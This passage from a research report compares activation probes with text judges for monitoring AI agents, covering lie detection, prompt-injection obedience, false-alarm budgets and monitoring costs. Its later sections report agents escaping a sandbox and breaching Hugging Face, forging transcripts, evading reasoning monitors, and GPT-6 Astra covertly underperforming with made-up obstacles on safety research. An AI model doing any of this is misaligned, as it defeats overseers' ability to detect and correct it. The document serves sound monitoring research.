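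According to Al Zami and colleagues, the text judge in the benchmark these denials come from couldn't detect such lies. This suggests that white-box access can catch lies a text judge misses, but the judge's failure may also be due to how researchers prompted it. EleutherAI's result suggests that a judge might do better if it first tried to answer the question itself.

A judge may also lack the agent's reasoning. Write $V$ for the visible text and $R$ for the hidden reasoning. Even for a judge that knows the weights, activations can then be informative, up to what the reasoning itself would reveal:

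$$I(Y; A \mid V, W) \le I(Y; R \mid V, W)$$

Reasoning text can improve detection considerably. Al Zami and colleagues tested two of their activation-based detectors on transcripts with and without the reasoning. Including it raised the mean AUROC from 0.657 to 0.758 for one detector and from 0.705 to 0.799 for the other. But anyone who can read activations from a serving engine can normally read the reasoning too, and showing that text to a judge is simpler than training a probe. The main exception would be a customer whose provider withheld the reasoning but returned a probe score.

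The remaining limit is computation. Sinha's Qwen judge had the agent's weights and its entire context, which is everything the theorem requires except unlimited computing power. It scored 0.615, compared with 0.853 for a probe on the same model's activations. The information was present, but prompting the model didn't recover it. Training on labelled examples overcame this problem for text monitors as well, so the judge's low score is only weak evidence that monitors need activations.

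Activations may also reduce the number of labelled examples a monitor needs. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, monitors given activations from one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while monitors given no activations and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90. The missing system prompt probably exaggerates this thirtyfold reduction. In Sinha's experiment, by contrast, the best word classifier needed no more examples than the probe.

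White-box access can have a practical but not absolute advantage over a text judge. Activations can make a pattern easier to learn or reduce the compute needed to detect it, and they can partly replace weights or reasoning that the judge lacks. The size of the advantage has to be measured, and it will tend to shrink as judges improve.

### A contest between lie detectors

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest held in July, provided a better text baseline than most papers do because prize money gave teams a reason to improve it. Teams tried to detect lies by models that had learned to lie or been told to. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it was false, and the contest inferred the model's beliefs from what it consistently said when nothing pressured it to lie.

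Teams could enter two tracks. In the text-only track, their detectors could read a conversation, query the suspect model and use Qwen 3.5 9B as a judge. The white-box track also gave detectors access to the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. The suspect models came from three model families and had between 27 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each detector ran without internet access and had 30 minutes to score 400 conversations.

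EleutherAI led both tracks for most of the month. The table gives AUROCs on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three families.

| Detector | Uses internals | Iris | Notus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text judge | No | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Organisers' best probe | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Organisers' weakest probe | Yes | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI's text detector | No | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
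| EleutherAI's detector with internals | Yes | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

Adding internals to EleutherAI's own text detector raised the mean AUROC by 0.019. The same white-box detector would appear to gain 0.187 if compared with the organisers' judge, almost ten times as much, but most of that difference came from better use of the same small judge. EleutherAI had the judge answer the question itself without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrite the reply as a numbered list of factual claims. The judge gave its verdict twice, with "honest" and "deceptive" in opposite orders, to cancel any bias toward the first option.

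Even the 0.019 may not come from activations. EleutherAI's white-box detector mainly added a step that gave the suspect model its own conversation and asked it, as an outside auditor, whether the reply was honest. The detector then used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". It used a linear probe only when the conversation included tool calls and the judge found no factual claims to check.

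The gain was also uneven. Internals raised the AUROC by 0.060 on Qwen's conversations in Notus but lowered it by 0.018 on Nemotron's. Balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, rose more clearly, from 0.832 to 0.890. That measure depends on each detector's threshold, so some of the improvement could come from better thresholds. EleutherAI doesn't report the detection rate at a low false positive rate, which an operator would need to know.

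On the last day, a team called SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on both tracks, with AUROCs of about 0.95 from text and 0.97 with internals. The gap between the tracks was again about 0.02.

EleutherAI suspects that the contest favored text judges, because most of the lies were false statements about checkable facts. A judge can identify the claim that Ovid wrote the *Aeneid* as false, but it would have much more difficulty detecting that an agent's report omits an inconvenient test result when the report contains no false sentence.

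Results on the contest's ten hidden test sets have since appeared for the white-box track. Al Zami and colleagues compared 30 published entries on the eight sets they could use, and the best averaged 0.868, well below the top validation scores. The winning method had the suspect model judge its own transcript, which uses the suspect's weights but needs no probe, much like the same-weights observer discussed earlier. The hardest set came from Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players hide their roles, and the best entry reached only 0.610 on it.

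After the contest, Al Zami and colleagues scored an ordinary linear probe on these sets. It averaged 0.784, which would have placed it fifth. The weak probe scores on the validation sets may therefore have understated how well probes work. The comparison isn't exact, because the official system may have read some fine-tuned models without their fine-tuning. Only one track has test scores, so there is no final increment to compare with the 0.02 on validation data.

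### Gao's tests at fixed false alarm budgets

Gao measured how much white-box access improves detection under a set limit on false alarms, which is the measure an operator needs. Each test compared a text monitor, a probe and a combination of the two, with thresholds set on separate harmless cases.

One test used the high-stakes conversations from McKenzie and colleagues' work. In another, monitors predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before it began its answer. The AgentDojo test, described in the first section, covered planted instructions. The table shows the share of positive cases each monitor caught, with 95% confidence intervals for the difference.

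| Target | False alarm budget | Text alone | Text and activations | Increment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 5% | 37.8% | 64.2% | +26.5 (15.3 to 42.7) |
| High-stakes inputs | 10% | 66.6% | 74.2% | +7.6 (−1.9 to 22.1) |
| Refusals | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | +10.6 (7.5 to 13.9) |
| Refusals | 10% | 74.1% | 78.2% | +4.1 (1.2 to 6.9) |
| Planted instructions | 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% | −2.6 (−7.9 to 0) |
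| Planted instructions | 10% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 0 |

The 26-point gain on high-stakes inputs is the largest, but it is the least informative about text judges because the text monitor used only word features. On the same kind of data, McKenzie and colleagues' best judge caught more cases than their best probe at a 1% false positive rate, so a proper judge would probably remove much of the gain. The gain also came from combining the probe with the text monitor. The probe alone beat the text monitor by 12 points at the 5% budget, with an interval that included zero, and trailed it by 2 points at 10%.

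The refusal result is stronger evidence. Here the text monitor combined word features with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of the test requests also appeared in the training data, but on the 762 that didn't, activations still added 8.3 points at the 5% budget and 3.4 points at 10%. On the full test, the combined monitor raised false alarms on 2.4% of the other requests, compared with 4.7% for text alone, so activations would probably have added more at equal false alarm rates.

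Gao didn't match the probe and the text judge for computation. If the Qwen model read the request separately for each forecast, it did about 14 times as much arithmetic as the 3-billion-parameter agent did to read it. Extracting activations from one layer takes very little computation by comparison, so the refusal probe may be more worthwhile for an operator on a small budget than its 11-point increment suggests. But the Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, is far from the best judge available, and the test doesn't show how much the probe would add to a stronger one.

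No method worked well on planted instructions at the 5% budget. Text alone caught 2 of the 38 cases and raised 2 false alarms on 75 harmless ones. A probe on the last token also caught 2, with no false alarms, and the combination caught 1. The probe that averaged activations over all tokens caught none, despite its AUROC of 0.92. With so few detections, the test could easily have missed a small difference in either direction, so these results don't show that text works better.

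At the 10% budget, the text monitor and the combination caught the same 22 cases. Both flagged 20% of the harmless cases, twice what the budget allowed. Gao's earlier checks on training data had also suggested that activations wouldn't help, since adding them lowered the AUROC by 0.014.

The fourth test used the web-browsing agent for which Gao could not set a threshold. Activations raised the AUROC by 0.02, which could be due to chance. Gao concludes that activations added predictive value on high-stakes inputs and refusals, but that none of the four tests established a working alarm.

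### Detecting an attack or predicting obedience

The refusal test may have given activations more room to improve on a text judge because whether an agent refuses depends on its weights. Two models with slightly different safety training could answer the same request differently. But whether an agent obeys a planted instruction also depends on its weights, and Gao found no gain from activations there. Sinha's experiment suggests one reason results on planted instructions are so inconsistent.

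Researchers often train a probe by comparing unsafe cases with all others, both attacked and clean. Sinha trained one this way, and it flagged all 141 unsafe cases before the agent acted, but also all 99 cases in which the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it. The probe had learned to recognise attacks, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.672. When Sinha trained the same kind of probe on attacked cases alone, the AUROC for predicting success rose to 0.763, and a logistic probe reached 0.853.

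The flawed training method produced different results on other models. On Mistral-7B, the probe predicted obedience fairly well but tended to rank clean cases above attacks that the agent had resisted. On OLMo-2-7B, it learned both to detect attacks and to predict obedience. A good score for a "prompt injection probe" therefore doesn't show whether it detects the attack or the agent's obedience. If it detected only the attack, an operator whose agent reads many hostile web pages and ignores most of them would get a false alarm from each page the agent ignored.

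The best text monitor also depends on the task. The Qwen judge recognised attacks with an AUROC of 0.985, while two trained word classifiers scored 0.908 and 0.790. The order reversed for predicting obedience, where the judge scored 0.615 and the better classifier scored 0.855. Probes would therefore seem to add a lot to attack detection if compared only with word classifiers, and a lot to predicting obedience if compared only with the judge. Compared with the better text monitor for each task, the probe gained 0.015 on attack detection and nothing on predicting obedience.

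### Distance from the training data

A probe's advantage can disappear, or become a disadvantage, when the test cases differ from those it learned from. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, monitors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and averaged 0.67 on other kinds. When models under pressure chose an answer they knew was wrong, monitors did best when given only the reply and its output probabilities. Adding activations from the hidden layers made them worse, and the full-access score for Llama was 0.49. More training data also tended to make monitors that used hidden layers worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably by fitting them more closely to the original kind.

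EleutherAI saw the same problem after the contest, when it ran five linear probes on 28 datasets. Every probe did very well on some datasets but rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one other. A text judge that is only prompted has no training examples to overfit, though its prompt still has to suit the kind of lie.

Word classifiers can be even more sensitive than probes to small changes in the data. In Sinha's main comparison, the training and test sets could contain different attacks on the same user task. When all cases from one user task were kept in the same set, the probe on Qwen fell from 0.853 to 0.795 and the best word classifier from 0.855 to 0.780. On Mistral, the classifier fell from 0.945 to 0.806, perhaps because it had partly memorised the tasks, and the probe overtook it despite falling from 0.896 to 0.856. On OLMo the two tied at 0.905.

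Larger changes gave mixed results. With four new styles of attack, the word classifier scored 0.794, a simple probe based on average activations 0.756, and the logistic probe only 0.572. On travel-booking tasks, the simple probe scored 0.837 and the word classifier 0.717, but these tasks included only 15 unsafe cases. Sinha picked the simple probe as the main monitor after seeing these results, so its performance on new tasks still needs an independent test.

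Training probes on much broader data may make them more reliable. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. On models with hidden goals, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe trained mainly on lies about which country a city is in. The new probe also read six layers instead of one, and the two studies tested partly different models, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement.

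Both scores cover only lies where the model's written reasoning showed its hidden goal. A text judge with access to that reasoning could have read the goal directly, and Al Zami and colleagues note that such a judge did well on models from the same collection. The 0.94 is encouraging for probes, but they could still add close to nothing over a judge that sees the reasoning.

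## When the added detection justifies the cost

The claims that white-box access lowers cost and improves detection need separate tests. To test the cost claim, an operator compares the cost of monitoring with and without white-box access at the same level of detection. To test the detection claim, the operator divides the extra spending by the number of additional detections, then checks whether spending the same money on the text monitor would catch more.

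### Replacing judge calls

The cost of a rented judge can be estimated from list prices. On 20 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $5 per million output tokens, according to the marketing company BlitzMetrics. At those prices, reading a 100,000-token trajectory once and writing a 300-token verdict costs about 10 cents. Checking after each of 50 steps costs about 42 cents, even with the history cached. For a million trajectories a month, the single reading would cost $101,500 and the step-by-step checks about $420,000.

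Suppose that serving an agent costs 50 cents per task. Extracting the agent's own activations for a probe then adds about 1 cent if it reduces throughput by 2%, and 33 cents if it reduces throughput by 40%.

Detection will rarely be exactly equal, so the operator also needs to know how many detections it gives up. Suppose the judge catches 60 harmful tasks a month. A probe placed in front of it forwards 10% of all traffic, including 95% of the harmful tasks the judge would have caught. The judge's bill falls to about $10,000. After paying $10,000 for extraction and $10,000 for upkeep, the operator saves about $71,000 a month but misses three more harmful tasks, which is about $24,000 saved per missed task. If a missed task costs more than that, the operator should keep sending everything to the judge.

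OpenAI now uses a system of this kind to detect misconduct by its own agents. The developers' accounts discussed earlier did not include this use of activations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that score every token the model generates and pass possible problems to increasingly expensive automated investigators. In August, the company estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. For a 50-cent task, 20% would be 10 cents, about the price of having Haiku read everything once.

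OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a later version in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go to a model that reads the text. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that OpenAI doesn't trust them to catch enough there. For other traffic, that model also reads a random 5% of what the probes clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company is still assessing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. OpenAI therefore seems to use probes mainly to reduce the cost of reading text.

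### The cost of one more catch

If the operator keeps the judge and adds a probe, the cost of each additional catch is

$$\text{cost per extra catch} = \frac{C_{\text{compute}} + C_{\text{review}} + C_{\text{upkeep}}}{N \times \pi \times \Delta}$$

where the three costs are what the probe adds each month, $N$ is the number of trajectories, $\pi$ is the base rate (the share that are harmful) and $\Delta$ is the gain in true positive rate.

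Every input in this example is an assumption. An operator runs a million trajectories a month, each 100,000 tokens long, and one in 10,000 is harmful. Adding an observer raises the true positive rate by 10 percentage points, so it catches 10 more of the 100 harmful trajectories. The observer processes 100 billion tokens, which costs $5,000 at $0.05 per million. It also raises the false positive rate by one percentage point, which adds about 10,000 false alarms and, at $5 per review, $50,000 in review costs. The total is $55,000 a month, or $5,500 for each additional harmful trajectory caught, before upkeep.

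Reviewing false alarms accounts for 91% of this cost. Reviewers would see 1,000 false alarms for every extra catch, and might start dismissing alarms without reading them properly.

The false positive rate rises in this example, whereas a fair measurement of the gain holds it fixed. The operator could raise the thresholds until the judge and the observer together produce no more false alarms than the judge did alone. If the full 10-point gain remained, each extra catch would cost only $500, but the higher thresholds would probably eliminate some of the gain.

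The assumed trajectory length is plausible but may be low for coding. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* reports a log of 115 requests containing 13.64 million prompt tokens, an average of about 119,000 per request. If those requests came from one task, its final history was probably longer than that average.

### Changing the assumptions

An observer that checks every step costs a large operator about 2 cents per task at the hosting costs worked out earlier, compared with 0.5 cents in the example. The ten-minute reviews assumed earlier cost $10 each, compared with $5 in the example. The table varies the example's inputs and leaves out upkeep.

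| Change to the example | Extra catches per month | Monthly cost | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $55,000 | $5,500 |
| Observer costs 2 cents per task | 10 | $70,000 | $7,000 |
| Review costs $10 | 10 | $105,000 | $10,500 |
| Both of these prices | 10 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Gain of 2 points | 2 | $55,000 | $27,500 |
| Gain of 26 points | 26 | $55,000 | $2,100 |
| One trajectory in 1,000 is harmful | 100 | $55,000 | $550 |
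| One in 100,000 is harmful | 1 | $55,000 | $55,000 |

Quadrupling the observer's price raises the cost per catch by only 27%, while a tenfold change in the base rate changes it tenfold. The base rate is usually the input operators know least well, because harmful trajectories are rare and some go undetected.

The operator could have a text judge screen the new alarms before a person sees them. The existing judge, given the same prompt, would probably dismiss the extra catches again because it already rated them as harmless, but a stronger judge might not. Having Claude Sonnet 5 read 10,000 flagged trajectories costs about $3,000 at the price BlitzMetrics lists from September, which is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If Sonnet dismissed 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the cost per extra catch would fall from $5,500 to about $1,300.

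The operator can also calculate the smallest gain that would pay for the monitor. If each catch prevents a loss of $V$ on average and the monitor adds a total cost of $C$, the gain has to exceed

$$\Delta^{*} = \frac{C}{N \times \pi \times V}$$

With the costs in the example and a loss of $50,000, this comes to 1.1 percentage points. With a loss of $2,000 it is 27.5 points, slightly more than the largest gain Gao measured.

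### The same calculation for three operators

A developer might run 10 million agent tasks a month, while a firm that hosts or rents an agent might run 30,000. The next table uses the base rate, the 10-point gain and the extra false alarms from the example. The assumed upkeep, including staff, is $100,000 a month for the developer and $10,000 for each firm. Extraction costs 1 cent per task, and the small firm's observer costs 14 cents per task because it checks every step.

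| | Developer, probe on its own agent | Firm hosting an open-weight agent, probe on the agent | Firm renting a closed agent, observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra catches per month | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Compute per extra catch | $1,000 | $1,000 | $14,000 |
| Review per extra catch | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Upkeep per extra catch | $1,000 | $33,300 | $33,300 |
| Total | $7,000 | $39,300 | $52,300 |

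Reviewing alerts costs the same per catch at any volume, since false alarms and catches both grow in proportion to traffic. Upkeep is mostly a fixed cost, so it costs more per catch when catches are rare, as at a firm with one extra catch every three months.

The 10-point gain is also least certain for the firm that rents its agent. In the only test described earlier that used closed agents, an observer's probe was barely better than chance. If the gain is only 2 points, each extra catch costs this firm over $260,000. The firm could cut costs by reading finished tasks overnight, or by sharing an observer with other firms that use the same agent, but first it needs evidence that an observer catches anything its judge misses.

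### Spending the same money on the text monitor

Even at a reasonable cost per catch, the observer isn't justified if the operator could catch more harmful tasks by spending the same $55,000 elsewhere. If part of its traffic has no monitor at all, the operator should probably start there. Haiku can read a task for 10 cents, and reviewing false positives adds about 5 cents per task, assuming a 1% false positive rate and $5 per review. At that rate, the money would cover about 363,000 more tasks, 36 of them harmful. A judge that catches 60% would find 22, more than twice as many as the observer adds.

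The July incident at Hugging Face, which began in evaluations where OpenAI wasn't running its misalignment monitors, shows how damaging a gap in coverage can be. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

An operator that already judges every task could collect more verdicts on each one. Once the trajectory is cached, another 300-token verdict from Haiku costs about 1.2 cents, so four more on every task would cost $46,000. Averaging five scores reduces random variation and gives the operator finer thresholds to choose from. But averaging won't help detect a kind of misconduct that the judge consistently misses.

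A stronger judge may recognize what the cheap one misses. The $55,000 would pay for Sonnet 5 to read the 18% of tasks that Haiku rated most suspicious. Since Google DeepMind's most expensive judge was no better than its mid-priced one, the operator should test the stronger model on its own data before paying for it.

Finally, the operator could lower the existing judge's threshold and pay for 11,000 more reviews, enough to cover a 1.1-point rise in the false alarm rate. When Gao raised the false alarm budget from 5% to 10%, the text monitor's detection rate rose by 12.8 points on refusals and 28.8 on high-stakes inputs, or about 2.6 and 5.8 points for each point added to the budget. At those rates, the lower threshold would add roughly three to six catches, compared with the observer's ten. Reviewing 11,000 random tasks instead would find only about one harmful case, though it would help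 estimate the base rate.

### The value of acting early

The formula counts a catch that comes after the damage the same as one that prevents it. The operator can correct for this by multiplying each catch by the share of the loss it comes early enough to prevent. If an overnight review prevents a fifth of the typical loss, ten of its catches are worth as much as two that stop the agent before it acts.

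A judge can also stop the agent in time, but the agent has to wait for it. The judge that Fayyazi and colleagues timed took 33 seconds per call. At that speed, checking each of an agent's 50 tool calls before it runs would add more than 27 minutes to a task. A probe that scores every call in under a tenth of a second and sends 5% of them to the judge would add about a minute and a half. This saving belongs in the comparison if users have to wait for the agent.

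A probe's speed matters less when people make the decision. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. In a real escape in September, the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At these response times, scoring a token a few seconds sooner makes little difference unless software can block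 the action automatically.

The September escape was also costly for OpenAI, which caught it quickly but still stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. An operator that counts only the damage an agent does to others will underestimate the cost of an incident.

### Rare and very large harms

An average loss per catch can hide the cases that matter most. The operator can instead add up the expected savings over different kinds of harm:

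$$\text{expected saving} = N \sum_{k} \pi_k \, \Delta_k \, v_k$$

For each kind $k$, $\pi_k$ is the base rate, $\Delta_k$ is the gain in detection, and $v_k$ is the loss that an alarm prevents. Suppose one trajectory in 10 million would cause a loss of $100 million, and the observer improves detection of such trajectories by 10 percentage points. At a million trajectories a month, the expected saving is $1 million a month, which is 18 times the observer's cost.

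But the operator would see one such trajectory every ten months, too few to measure either the base rate or the gain. If the true gain for sabotage on this scale is zero, the observer saves nothing, however large the loss. Large harms are a good reason to spend more on monitoring in general. To choose an observer over a better judge, the operator also needs some reason to think the observer would catch sabotage like this, for example from results on similar staged cases.

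### If written reasoning becomes less informative

Most measurements of the gain from activations compare them with the text that current models write. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, text judges may catch fewer harmful cases and the gain from activations may grow. Suppose a text judge now catches 60% of harmful cases, and adding an activation probe raises that to 65%. If the judge alone fell to 40% and the combination stayed at 65%, the gain would rise from 5 percentage points to 25.

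OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

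In tests with reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also seemed to behave better than Sol in ordinary work, with about half as many flags for more serious misalignment in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might get fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

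OpenAI researchers later noticed that Astra, without being instructed to evade anything, was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles on safety research tasks. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account that in most of these sessions, Astra's reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform and the company's misalignment monitors didn't flag the behavior. On otherwise matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as capabilities research. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model may have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them openly.

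OpenAI found that a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz therefore predicts that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters, but grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts. Changes in architecture could make reasoning monitors less useful sooner. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes a token through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation between written words. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

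All of this makes text less dependable, but a probe might miss the same cases. OpenAI's overview doesn't include a test of whether a probe would catch what Astra leaves out. An operator should therefore prepare for the possibility that probes will add more detection in the future, but leave that gain out of this year's cost per catch.

### Whether to build access before the gain is proven

One argument for investing early is that an operator can't set up extraction, train probes and hire people in the middle of an incident. Henry describes one example, the investigation of the July attack. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board to work from, and couldn't query the main model involved. METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.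 A probe that scored the activations as the model produced them would have left a record that later edits to the transcript couldn't change, but a protected copy of the original text would have solved the same problem at much lower cost.

The main argument against white-box monitoring is that an unproven monitor would take money and staff away from closing gaps in text coverage, and one such gap let the July incident go unnoticed. Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, agents and long reasoning. A probe can also become less useful for monitoring if developers use it for training. In November, Goodfire presented a method that rewards models partly on signals from a probe. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the method only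 on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A model trained this way might learn to keep the probe's score low, so an operator shouldn't rely on the same probe as its monitor.

The decision depends on how much an operator loses by waiting. A developer with a capable serving team has a good case for building now, because it can add an extraction path at little cost and a ready system would be valuable if written reasoning kept deteriorating. A firm that hosts an open-weight agent can wait and lose little if it saves the exact tokens and the version of the weights, because it can recompute the activations later. It would go without live blocking in the meantime, but it would lose no training data. A firm that rents its agent loses even less by waiting, since an observer can read last year's transcripts as easily as today's. Both firms need permission to keep the text, so they should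 arrange that first.

### A staged trial

An operator trying a probe can start with an offline comparison on recorded trajectories. Before seeing results, it should write down the false positive rate it can tolerate and use the break-even formula to calculate the smallest gain in detection that would justify the probe's cost. It should give the text judge the same labelled examples and budget as the probe, and spend the judge's budget on whichever alternative above looks strongest. If, per 100 harmful cases, adding the probe catches 15 that the judge alone would miss but misses 5 that the judge alone would catch, the operator needs about 150 harmful cases for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Most operators will have to stage many of these cases.

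Staged cases may not resemble real misconduct, and models may recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI saw more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore treats fixed evaluations as one source of evidence, alongside adversarial testing and monitoring during training and deployment.

A probe that passes offline should therefore run in shadow mode on real traffic, without stopping anything. In the example with a million trajectories, the operator would expect ten extra catches in a month, among about 10,000 false alarms. To look for those catches, it can review the few hundred highest-scoring cases that the judge cleared. To estimate how many alarms are false, it can review a separate random sample of them. A text judge can also read some of what the probe clears, as OpenAI's reviewer does. A firm with 30,000 tasks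 a month can't confirm its gain this way. Even if the 10-point gain were real, the firm would have a 5% chance of seeing no extra catch in ten months, so it has to rely more on staged attacks.

Before using the probe for real, the operator locks the threshold, the action that follows an alarm and the monthly review budget, then measures the results on traffic that wasn't used to choose those settings. The operator also sets a limit in advance on the cost per extra catch. If the probe exceeds that limit over the agreed period, the operator switches it off and moves the money to the best text alternative from the offline comparison. If the agent's model or tools change, the operator unlocks the settings and returns the probe to shadow mode while the text judge continues to run.
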